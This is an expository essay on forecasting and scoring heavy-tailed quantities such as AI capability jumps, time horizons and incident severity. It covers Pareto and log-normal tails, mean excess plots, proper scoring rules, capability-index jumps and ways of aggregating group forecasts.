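# Forecasting and scoring AI capability surprises and incident severity when outcomes are heavy-tailed

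## Heavy tails, forecasts and scores

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The proof came out of work with the company's model Claude. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that days earlier the central estimate on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, had been 2035.

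How bad that miss was depends on the kind of quantity being forecast. Some quantities stay close to their average, and a forecaster who misses one by a wide margin has probably made a mistake. Others are heavy-tailed, which means that rare, very large values account for much of their total or average, and even a good forecaster should expect a wide miss now and then. Statisticians learned to describe such quantities while studying floods, insurance losses and wars. Whether the size of AI capability jumps or the harm done by AI incidents is also heavy-tailed is a newer question, and discussing it requires some vocabulary from the older work.

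### Heights, cities and wars

An average is much more useful for describing adult height than town population. Most American men are fairly close to 180 centimetres tall, and Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, calculates that the tallest man on record (272 centimetres) was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest (57). New York, with 8 million people, has at least 150,000 times the population of Duffield, Virginia, with 52. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 people in the 2000 census, but Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, consider that figure unhelpful for most purposes because a large share of the population lives in places several orders of magnitude bigger.

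The severity of wars has an even heavier tail than the size of towns. Newman plots 119 wars between 1816 and 1980 by battle deaths per 10,000 inhabitants of the countries that fought. The First World War is at 141.5 and the Second at 106.3, but the highest figure is 382.4, for a war between Paraguay and Bolivia in the 1930s. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) says that the deadliest wars control the average in data like these, so a figure for the "average war" mostly reflects a handful of cases.

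Extreme totals also arise differently when tails are heavy. In an example from *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), two people's heights add up to 4.10 metres, and the most likely combination is 2.05 metres each. On a bell curve, two outcomes at least three standard deviations above the mean are about 1,800 times as likely as one outcome at least six above it. War deaths are heavy-tailed, so if the deaths in two wars add up to an enormous number, the best guess is one enormous war and one ordinary one.

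### The chance of exceeding x

The tail probability is the chance that an outcome exceeds a stated threshold x. For an exponential quantity (the usual model for the time between phone calls), the tail probability falls by the same factor with every equal step in x. If the chance of exceeding 10 is 1 in 28, the chance of exceeding 20 is 1 in 784. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) defines a quantity as heavy-tailed when its tail probability falls more slowly than exponentially. *Economic Networks* (2022), a textbook, gives a formal definition: X is light-tailed, or thin-tailed, if the average of e^(tX) is finite for some t above zero, as it is for a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if that average is infinite for every t above zero.

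The simplest heavy tail is the Pareto law. Vilfredo Pareto found it among the highest incomes, and for city populations the same law goes by the name of Zipf, as *The Gompertz-Zipf city size distribution and urban allometry* (2026) explains. In its basic form it reads

P(X > x) = x^(−α), for x of at least 1.

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling x divides the chance of exceeding it by 2^α, whatever the starting value. With α = 1.5, an outcome above 200 is 2.8 times rarer than one above 100, and the same ratio holds for outcomes above 2 million and 1 million. The example of the two wars follows from this, since at that α one outcome above 200 is about 350 times as likely as two independent outcomes above 100.

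The same function gives the mean, because the mean of a positive quantity equals the area under its tail probability. Between 0 and 1 that area is 1, because the outcome is always at least 1. Beyond 1 it is the integral of x^(−α), which equals 1/(α − 1) when α is above 1. The mean is therefore α/(α − 1), which is 1.5 for α = 3, 3 for α = 1.5 and 11 for α = 1.1. When α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite. The variance depends on the mean of X squared, which is finite only when α is above 2. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, state the general rule that the mean of X^p is finite if and only if α exceeds p.

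A distribution can have an infinite mean even though any list of real wars has a finite average. Newman explains that this average can differ enormously from one sample to the next, so it is a poor guide to the next sample.

Newman, like Clauset and colleagues, reports the exponent of the probability density, α, which is one larger than the tail index. Subtracting 1 from Newman's fitted exponents gives a tail index of 0.80 for the intensity of wars, 1.09 for the fortunes of the richest Americans, 1.30 for the populations of US cities and 2.51 for sales of bestselling books. At face value, these fits imply that the intensity of wars has no finite mean, and that city populations have a finite mean but no finite variance. The fits hold only above some minimum size (40,000 people for the cities), and Newman regards some of them as unconfirmed. Clauset and colleagues tested 24 data sets that other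 researchers had conjectured to follow power laws. They ruled out a power law for some, and where it passed their tests, they say only that the data are consistent with it.

The main alternative is the log-normal distribution, under which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The log-normal is heavy-tailed by the definition above, yet its mean, variance and all higher moments are finite. A finite mean can still mislead, since most outcomes may fall far below it. In the log-normal example that Taleb and colleagues plot, 85% of outcomes fall below the mean, and half fall below 13% of the mean.

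Suppose three quantities all have a mean of 3: an exponential, a log-normal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, and a Pareto with α = 1.5. Their chances of exceeding various thresholds are as follows.

| Threshold | Exponential | Log-normal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 18 | 1 in 32 |
| 100 | 1 in 300 trillion | 1 in 340 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | effectively never | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
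| 10,000 | effectively never | 1 in 4.7 million | 1 in 1 million |

The exponential, log-normal and Pareto distributions give similar chances of exceeding 10, but the exponential's chance of exceeding 100 is negligible. The log-normal is more likely than the Pareto to exceed 1,000. The Pareto overtakes it further out and is more than a hundred times as likely to exceed 100,000. A record of a few hundred events would contain almost nothing from the range where these two distributions diverge, which is where the worst cases lie.

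### The average excess over a threshold

A practical sign of a power law in data is the behavior of the mean excess, the average amount by which outcomes above a threshold u exceed it. Ghosh and Resnick (2009), in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, write it as M(u) = E[X − u | X > u]. For an exponential distribution, it is constant. If the times between phone calls are exponential with an average of three minutes, somebody who has already waited ten minutes still has three to go on average.

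Under a Pareto law, the mean excess grows in proportion to the threshold u. Outcomes above u follow the same law scaled up by u, so their average size, called the tail expectation, is uα/(α − 1). Subtracting u gives a mean excess of u/(α − 1). At α = 1.5, the tail expectation is 3u and the mean excess is 2u, so outcomes that pass 10 exceed it by 20 on average, and outcomes that pass 100 exceed it by 200. Learning that a loss has passed some alarming level should therefore also raise the estimate of how far past that level it will go.

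*Consistency bands for the mean excess function* (2015) gives the rule of thumb that a rising mean excess indicates a heavy tail, a flat one an exponential tail, and a falling one a light tail. The log-normal's mean excess also rises, but along a curve that bends below a straight line, and the bend is easy to miss in a small sample. The method fails for the heaviest tails, those with α of 1 or less, because they have no finite mean excess. An analyst can still draw the plot, since sample averages are always finite, but Ghosh and Resnick prove that it approaches a random curve rather than a fixed line as the sample grows.

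### Forecasts, calibration and scores

A point forecast is a single number or date. A predictive distribution assigns probabilities to all possible outcomes, and forecasters usually report a few of its quantiles. The 80th percentile is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has an 80% chance of staying below, and the median is the 50th percentile.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium problem* (2024), which covers a short list of famous mathematical problems including the Riemann hypothesis, illustrates the difference. In one snapshot of answers from 17 forecasters, the median date was December 2035. The same pooled forecast gave a 26.5% probability to a date before 2030 and 7.3% to a date after January 2070. Quoting only the median would leave out the roughly one-in-four chance of a solution this decade.

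Many AI forecasts concern the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates time horizons from performance on over a hundred software tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls a January forecast of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. By early March, Cotra considered these numbers much too conservative. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had been estimated at about 12 hours in February, and Cotra now guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was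 imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that included all three January quantiles.

Cotra's three quantiles do not determine the tail. The ratios between them are roughly equal (24 is 1.6 times 15, and 40 is 1.7 times 24), which fits a log-normal. A log-normal through the upper two gives about a 1% chance of more than 100 hours. If the tail above 40 hours instead follows a power law with index 1.5, the quantiles stay the same but that chance rises to 5%. The difference between the two forecasts becomes visible only if something extreme happens.

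A heavy tail also makes it hard to choose a single number as a forecast. For the Pareto law with α = 1.5, the median is 1.6 and the mean is 3, but about one draw in 5,200 exceeds 300. Every distribution has a median, and it can be worth knowing, so Taleb and colleagues go too far in calling single-variable forecasting in such domains a violation of "both common sense and probability theory". Their objection does hold against using the median, or an average of past data, as a guide to the worst case.

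A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events they give a 10% probability will happen, and about one in five outcomes will exceed their 80th percentile. A single outcome can almost never show whether a forecaster is calibrated, and checking small probabilities takes a long record. A forecaster who correctly gives 1% to each of 100 independent events will see none of them happen 37% of the time. A forecaster can also be calibrated while knowing very little. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every morning is calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

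A score grades a forecast once the outcome is known, and it can reward sharpness as well as calibration. Its design matters because forecasters respond to it. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% then does best, on average, by saying 100%. Under a proper scoring rule, reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The Brier score and the log score are both proper, but they differ sharply in how heavily they penalize a big surprise.

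### What people call a surprise

A capability surprise is an AI result that earlier forecasts gave a low probability or that evaluations gave no sign of. People use the term for three situations that need different treatment.

A yes/no event has no size, so when one happens that forecasters thought unlikely, heavy tails do not directly affect how surprising it is. The surprise depends on how low a probability they gave it, which depends on the time window. Suppose a forecaster's median date for a breakthrough is nine years away, and they think it equally likely in each year if it has not already happened. They would give it about 7% in the next twelve months and 0.15% in the next week, so the same belief can look reasonable or foolish depending on the window in the question.

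A number can also come in far above its forecast, such as a time horizon or the severity of an incident (the harm one incident does, not how often incidents happen). Heavy tails matter most for these surprises, because nothing near the forecast limits the size of the miss. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Two surprises that look equally large on the time-horizon scale may therefore reflect quite different amounts of progress.

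An event can also arrive years before its forecast date, as the Riemann proof did. Mowshowitz (2026) cautions in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that many Metaculus users do not keep their numbers current, so their real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. An event can't happen before its forecast is made, so a forecast of 2035 made in 2026 can be at most nine years too late, but it can be too early by any amount. An early arrival may therefore look modest when counted in years, even if the jump in ability behind it was large. If a capability doubles every six months, reaching a level one year early means the capability is four times what was forecast for that date.

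The median date alone does not determine how surprised a forecaster should be. A forecaster whose prediction was a bell curve centered on 2035, with a standard deviation of three years, gave roughly one chance in a thousand to arrival by 2026. The forecaster with the constant yearly chance had the same median but gave 7% to the first year.

Forecasters can turn numbers and dates into yes/no questions by setting a threshold, such as whether the time horizon will exceed 40 hours by the end of the year or whether the proof will come before 2030. These questions are easy to grade, but the score ignores how far the outcome lands from the threshold. The same forecast gets the same score whether the outcome is 41 hours or 400.

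## Which AI quantities can have heavy tails

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. A model's percentage score on one cannot have a heavy tail because it cannot exceed 100%. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, counts every distribution with a finite range as thin-tailed. A forecaster who expects a score of 60% can underestimate it by at most 40 points.

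Changing the units can remove that ceiling. Suppose a forecaster thinks a future model will fail on between 0 and 10% of tasks, with every rate in that range equally likely. The average number of tasks per failure is 1 divided by the failure rate, and the chance that it exceeds x is 10/x for any x above 10. This is a power law with a tail index of 1, so its mean is infinite. Newman gives the general rule that if a quantity has positive probability density at zero, its reciprocal has a tail index of 1. Anyone who wants to leave a system running unattended cares about tasks per failure, and on that scale going from 99% to 99.9% success is a much bigger step than going from 50% to 90%.

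Financial losses and the number of people harmed are capped by the world's wealth and population, but these limits are so far above an ordinary incident that they hardly matter in practice. Such losses could become heavy-tailed through a mechanism that Newman describes, from work by Reed and Hughes, in which something grows exponentially until it stops at a random time. For example, if the damage from malicious software doubles every day and there is an even chance each day that somebody stops it, the chance of reaching a given level of damage halves each time that level doubles, so the tail index is 1. If the daily chance of stopping it is three in four, each doubling divides the chance by four and the index is 2. A faster response would therefore make the tail thinner as well as lowering the typical loss.

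Arrival dates can be heavy-tailed only towards the far future. In the earlier example of a breakthrough with a median wait of nine years, the probability of waiting more than 44 years is about 3% if the yearly chance is constant and known. If the forecaster is unsure of the yearly chance and describes it with an exponential distribution that gives the same median wait, the probability of waiting longer than t years is 9/(9 + t). The probability of waiting more than 44 years is then 17%, and the average wait is infinite. The probability of arrival within the first year changes much less, from 7% to 10%. Early arrivals, which are the ones that surprise people, depend on the near end of the distribution, so a forecaster can infer little about them from a heavy tail at the far end.

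### An uncertain growth rate

Time horizons have no ceiling in principle, and they have been growing roughly exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. If g is the number of doublings a year, the time horizon t years from now is today's horizon multiplied by

2^(g × t).

Because g appears in an exponent, modest uncertainty about g becomes very large uncertainty about the result. The type of tail the result has depends on the shape of the forecaster's probability distribution for g.

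If the belief is normal (a bell curve), the logarithm of the future horizon is also normal, so the horizon is log-normal and has a heavy tail and a finite mean at every date.

If the belief about g is exponential, the factor by which the horizon grows follows a power law. Suppose the chance that g exceeds v is e^(−λv). The horizon grows by more than a factor x if g exceeds log₂(x)/t, which has probability x^(−λ/(t ln 2)). The tail index, λ/(t ln 2), shrinks as t grows, so the same belief about g gives a heavier tail for forecasts further ahead. Newman derives the general result that the exponential of an exponentially distributed quantity follows a power law.

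A gamma distribution is a more reasonable belief about g than an exponential, which makes zero growth the most likely rate. A gamma can peak at a positive rate, and it excludes negative growth, but far above the peak it falls off almost like an exponential. For example, suppose g has a gamma distribution with a mean of 2 doublings a year and a shape parameter of 10, so its rate parameter is 10/2 = 5. The growth factor after t years then has a power-law tail with index 5/(t ln 2), or about 7.2/t, apart from a logarithmic factor. Its mean is (1 − t ln 2/5)^(−10), which is finite only while t is below 5/ln 2, or about 7.2 years.

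The table compares this belief with a normal distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation. The growth factors are multiples of today's time horizon.

| Years ahead | Tail index (gamma) | Median (gamma) | Mean (gamma) | Mean (normal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 56 | 216 | 152 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 810 | 135,000 | 11,300 |
| 7 | 1.03 | 12,000 | 1.9 quadrillion | 1.8 million |
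| 8 | 0.9 | 45,000 | infinite | 31 million |

The two beliefs are hard to tell apart. The gamma gives a 5% chance to growth above 3.14 doublings a year, and the normal gives the same chance to growth above 3.04. Their mean horizons differ because of growth rates that both forecasters consider very unlikely. Far out in the gamma's tail, each extra doubling a year is about 148 (e^5) times less likely. Over seven years, that extra doubling multiplies the horizon by only 128, so the contributions of higher growth rates to the mean eventually shrink toward zero. Over eight years the factor is 256, and the contributions grow without limit.

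If the average g is higher, the mean forecast becomes infinite sooner. At the current doubling time, g is about 3.3, and a gamma distribution over g with that mean and the same shape gives a finite mean forecast for only 4.3 years.

The infinite mean comes from the forecaster's belief about growth, and ruling out growth above some maximum makes it finite. The mean then depends on the maximum chosen. Eight years ahead, the mean growth factor is about 320 million with a cap of 5 doublings a year and about 4 trillion with a cap of 10. Yet under the uncapped belief, the chance of growth above 5 doublings a year was only about 1 in 4,500.

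A normal model can also produce heavy tails if the forecaster has to estimate its variance from data. Weitzman modelled this for consumption growth in a warming world, using normal observations and a prior that puts no upper limit on their variance. After any finite number of observations, the belief about future growth is a Student-t distribution, which has power-law tails. The exponential of such a quantity has an infinite mean, which makes the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption infinite in Weitzman's model. If the logarithm of a time horizon is forecast this way, the mean time horizon is infinite even for next month. A sensible forecaster doesn't expect that, which is a reason to distrust the mean as a summary.

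### Crossing a threshold

A heavy tail can also arise when a small change pushes a system past a threshold. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models this with catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that change abruptly. One number describes the state of the AI system, such as its degree of misalignment. A control parameter c, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks, varies at random and is assumed to have some chance of falling on either side of a critical value c₀. Below c₀, the system stays in a safe state and does little or no damage. Above c₀, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant one, causing damage that increases with the size of the jump.

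The tail then depends on the shape of the jump, and Perrier allows two shapes. In one, the damage is greatest just past the threshold and is proportional to (c − c₀)^(−k). Damage exceeds y only if c lands in a narrow strip above c₀, whose width shrinks as y^(−1/k), so the tail index is 1/k whatever the overall distribution of c, provided it has some density at the threshold. This generalizes Newman's rule for reciprocals.

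In the other case, damage starts small and grows as (c − c₀)^k, so large damage requires c to go far beyond the threshold c₀. The tail of the damage therefore depends on the tail of c. If k = 1 and c has an exponential tail, for example, the damage has an exponential tail too. Damage has a power-law tail only if the modeller assumes one for c.

Perrier's argument mixes these cases. The theorem assumes that the jump grows without limit as c approaches c₀ from above, but in the worked example the jump shrinks to zero there. The theorem also contains an error. Damage exceeds y when c lands between c₀ and a point just above it, which moves towards c₀ as y increases. The theorem instead uses the chance that c exceeds that point. Taken literally, this leaves a fixed chance of exceeding every level of damage, however high.

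The repaired version shows only that damage is heavy-tailed if it grows without bound near a threshold in this particular way. Perrier has no data and doesn't say what the control parameter would be in a real AI system. Nobody has used the model to show that damage from an AI system behaves like this. Perrier suggests monitoring such parameters and keeping them away from the threshold, but an operator would first have to identify the parameter and locate the threshold without crossing it.

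### The size of a jump depends on the scale

AI capability has no natural unit. Most people would agree that a model that can prove new theorems is better at mathematics than one that can only do school algebra, but nothing determines whether that gap is larger or smaller than the gap between school algebra and arithmetic. We can't describe the distribution of capability jumps without comparing the sizes of such gaps.

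The closest thing to a general measure of AI capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks. Its scale has no maximum, and Epoch's researchers chose the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve relating capability to score. Assuming a different curve shape could change the gaps between models while keeping their ranking much the same. Epoch AI says a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It adds that other quantities need not be linear in ECI, and that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

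In Epoch AI's table of scores, the record rose 17 times between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, by 36.3 points in total. The median gain was 2.0 points. The two largest were 6.6 for o1-mini and 6.0 for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), and together they made up 35% of the total. If the gains had followed an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed, the two largest of 17 would also have made up about 35% on average, so the gains show no sign of a heavy tail on this scale. But 17 gains are too few to rule one out, and many are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. For example, the 90% interval for o1-mini's score runs from 133.0 to 138.0.

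Converting the same scores to time horizons, at 5 points per doubling, keeps the models' ranking but changes which jumps look large. Measured in hours, the largest jump is GPT-5.5 Pro's, which accounts for 32% of the total rise. The o1-mini jump, the largest in ECI points, falls to eleventh of 17 and accounts for less than 2%. The conversion can also create a heavy tail. If gains in ECI points were exponential with a mean of 2.1, the factor by which each new record multiplied the time horizon would follow a power law with an index of about 3.4.

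So the claim that capability jumps are heavy-tailed is incomplete until it names a scale. With a suitable choice of scale, someone could make almost any set of jumps look heavy-tailed or thin-tailed. Some claims do not depend on that choice:

- Which of two models is better on a given test, and which held the record at a given time.
- The date on which something happened.
- Whether a system completed a particular task, such as proving a particular theorem.
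- Money lost and people harmed, which have units of their own.

Medians and other quantiles convert directly from one scale to another, but means and tail indices do not. Probabilities of passing a threshold do not change with the scale, because a time horizon above 40 hours is the same event whether one records it in hours or in logarithms.

Rankings are also weakened by their dependence on when companies release models. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported in July 2026 that the ECI lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for about a year. A company that splits one advance into five releases can produce five lead changes and no large jump. The size of a jump also depends on which earlier model is the baseline. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, a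 year of progress at the frontier was about equal to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In the later table that gap is 12.4 points, but GPT-5 beat the best model before it, o3-pro, by only 2.5.

A change in the rate of progress can also matter more than any single jump. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that progress had accelerated on three of four capability measures. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. A forecaster who allowed for the jump but kept the old slope would have underestimated capability by more each month.

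Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, 11.5 points above Claude Fable 5's June score. The earlier trend had implied 167.7 for early November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.2 to 173.7, so the latest record was again high, at or slightly above the top of the interval. Epoch AI built that interval from Student-t distributions, the same family as in Weitzman's model. If the forecast were converted into hours, the ends of the interval would still be usable, but the mean would be infinite.

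Gains are more lopsided inside automated improvement runs, in which an AI model repeatedly revises a policy (the rules by which a system acts). *Program Distillation* (2026) covers 244 runs with positive gains, and in these nearly all the improvement usually came from the first successful revision. Changes to a policy's structure produced at least a quarter of a run's total gain in 12.8% of attempts, compared with 2.3% for changes to its parameters. Among changes that set a new record, the 75th-percentile contribution was 72.5% of the total gain for structural changes and 6.0% for parameter changes. A share of a total cannot exceed 100%, so these figures do not show a heavy tail in the strict sense. They also may not apply to new model releases, which usually combine many changes.

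### Jumps in older technologies

Older technologies offer a longer record. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in areas such as explosives, bridges and ships. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. A new record 200 units above the last one, on a trend of 2 units a year, counts as 100 years of progress. Ten events produced jumps of more than a century that clearly broke from the trend. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend, or 38% in trends that had at least one.

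AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Neither of the two AI cases, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the 2012 image-recognition system AlexNet, had a jump of even ten years of progress. For AlexNet, the researchers tried the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse, but they had only two years of earlier competition results to set the trend.

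Even when measured in years, the size of a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure then standing. The warship-size data contained 17 jumps of between 10 and 100 years relative to the usual linear or exponential trends, and none relative to a hyperbolic trend.

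The method can also produce extreme values by itself, because it divides each jump by the previous rate of progress. Where that rate was close to zero, even a moderate jump counts as thousands of years of progress. Newman notes the same effect in measurements of fractional change, where dividing by numbers close to zero creates a power-law tail. The range of sizes in this record, from ten years to about ten thousand, is therefore weak evidence that the jumps themselves were heavy-tailed.

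## Why forecasts of the average fail

People who plan for losses usually ask for the average first. When losses are heavy-tailed, the average is especially hard to forecast because much of it comes from outcomes so rare that a record of past cases may not contain one.

### How much of the average the largest outcomes supply

Take a Pareto law that starts at 1, with α above 1 so that the mean is finite. The top fraction p of outcomes are those above p^(−1/α), the level at which the tail probability equals p. Their average size is that level times α/(α − 1), and multiplying by p gives their contribution to the mean. The mean itself is α/(α − 1), so their share of it is

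p^(1 − 1/α).

| Tail index α | Mean | Share from the top 1% | Share from the top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 22% | 5% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66% | 43% |

By comparison, the tallest 1% of men account for about 1.1% of men's total height. Newman derives the same formula and uses it to calculate that the largest 10% of US cities hold about 60% of the country's population.

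When α is 1.1, the true mean is 11, but the lowest 99% of outcomes average only 3.8. A record of 100 outcomes has a 37% chance of containing none from the top 1%, in which case its average will be around 3.8. Even a record of a million outcomes has a 37% chance of containing none from the top millionth, in which case its average will be around 7.9.

A few records have averages above the true mean. About one in 250 records of 100 cases contains an outcome above 10,000, which by itself puts the record's average above 100. So an estimate of the mean from past cases will usually be too low, and occasionally far too high.

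Records also make the tail look milder than it is. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, simulated samples at α = 1.1 and measured the share of the total that came from the top 1%. The true share is 65.8%, but samples of 1,000 gave 40.5% on average, and samples of 100 million still gave only 60.7%. An analyst could easily mistake the effect of a growing sample for rising inequality.

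### Why more data help slowly

For a bell curve, the typical error of an average of n observations shrinks as n^(−1/2), so four times as much data halves it. For a Pareto law with α between 1 and 2, the error shrinks as n^(−(1 − 1/α)) once n is large, so halving it takes 8 times as much data at α = 1.5 and 2,048 times as much at α = 1.1. The share formula has the same exponent because the error is roughly the part of the mean that comes from the top 1/n of outcomes, which a record of n outcomes may or may not include.

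Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, estimates how many observations from a heavy-tailed distribution give as reliable an average as 30 from a normal distribution. For the "80/20" distribution, in which the top 20% hold 80% of the total (α is about 1.14), the estimate is more than a billion. Taleb and colleagues later raised it to 10^14. Both figures are too high, because the formula behind the 2018 figure does not follow from the paper's own definition, which gives between one and two million.

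That is still far more observations than anyone has for wars or pandemics, and it would leave a typical error of about a quarter of the mean. But the correction matters for milder tails. Taleb and colleagues suggest treating any variable with α of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast in practice. Their rule is too strict, because at 2.5, by the same definition, fewer than 100 observations are equivalent to 30 from a bell curve.

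People often report a standard deviation alongside the mean to show how much outcomes vary. When α is 2 or less, the true standard deviation is infinite. The standard deviation of a sample is still finite, but it mostly reflects the largest value and keeps growing as the sample grows. At α = 1.1, a hundred times more data typically makes it more than six times larger.

Even a finite standard deviation can mislead. At α = 3 the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so "1.5 plus or minus 0.87" includes values below 1, which are impossible. The chance of an outcome at least five standard deviations above the mean is 1 in 198, but a reader who assumed a bell curve would put it at about 1 in 3.5 million.

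### A point forecast needs a stated target

If a forecaster knows that a loss follows a Pareto law with α = 1.5, both the mean, 3, and the median, 1.6, are honest answers to a request for a forecast. The error measure determines which one scores better.

Under absolute error, the penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome. Raising the forecast slightly brings it closer to every outcome above it and further from every outcome below it, by the same amount each time. The best forecast is therefore the median, with half the outcomes on each side. Squared error weights each miss by its size, so distant outcomes affect the best forecast more than near ones do, and that forecast is the mean.

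In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price to show what happens when forecasters aren't told which statistic to forecast, such as the mean or the median. A "statistician" knew how the simulation generated the prices and reported the true mean each day. An "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Lower scores are better.

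| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error divided by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The pessimist had a lower absolute error than the statistician, and the optimist did best when errors were divided by the forecast. On percentage error, which divides by the outcome, the statistician's score was 18 times the pessimist's. The statistician had the right information but forecast a different quantity from the one these measures reward. Reporting the median each day would have cut the statistician's absolute error to 0.86, the lowest of all. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a point forecast should either announce the error measure in advance or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile.

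The median and mean of an AI forecast can be very different. In the earlier example of a forecaster with a gamma-shaped belief about growth, the median time horizon five years ahead was 810 times today's and the mean was 135,000 times today's. That forecaster should report the median if scored by absolute error and the mean if scored by squared error.

Asking forecasters for the mean and scoring them by squared error does not solve the problem over a short record, because the best score goes to whoever came closest to that record's average. At α = 1.1, the true mean is 11, but most records of 1,000 outcomes average less than 7.5. In all of those records, a forecaster who said 4 scores better than one who said 11.

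### The mean and the median of a group

Someone who summarises a group's forecasts must also choose between the median and the mean. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports 1,321 AI researchers' estimates of the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% and a mean of 50.5% for the audience at a public event at Harvard. The median and mean are close when answers spread evenly around the middle, and they differ when a minority gives much higher or lower numbers than everyone else.

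The mean forecast can be less alarming than the median. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from about 2012 and 2013 in which experts assumed that AI had reached human level and estimated the chance that it would then far surpass people. The mean estimate was 19% within two years, and the median was 10%. Within thirty years, the mean was 62% and the median 75%, because a minority of doubters pulled the mean down.

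A third method converts each probability to odds and takes the geometric mean. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds. The methods give very different weight to a minority of forecasters, as an example with 100 made-up forecasters shows.

| What the 100 forecasters say | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
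| All say 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 90 say 1%, 10 say 50% | 5.9% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 90 say 1%, 10 say 90% | 9.9% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 90 say 1%, 10 say one in a million | 0.9% | 1% | 0.4% |

The ten dissenters' forecasts do not affect the median. They raise the mean a lot if the dissenters expect the event, but barely lower it if the dissenters dismiss it. The geometric mean of odds changes in both cases, but a single forecast of exactly zero would make it zero.

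On ordinary questions, ignoring outlying answers tends to help. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares the median and mean of a group's forecasts by Brier score, for which lower is better. Among superforecasters, people whom earlier tournaments had identified as unusually accurate, the median scored 0.1110 and the mean 0.1123. Among the general public the gap was larger, at 0.1450 against 0.1586. The paper's explanation is that if individual errors are symmetric around the right answer, the median is unbiased and the mean is not. These results don't settle what to do about rare extremes, because discarding outliers works well when they are mostly mistakes, but on a question about a rare disaster they may reflect real knowledge.

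*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) proves that the mean, the median and similar averages are inefficient whenever forecasters disagree. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and two people with independent evidence forecast 30% and 40%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would forecast 72%, but every average of the two forecasts lies between 30% and 40%.

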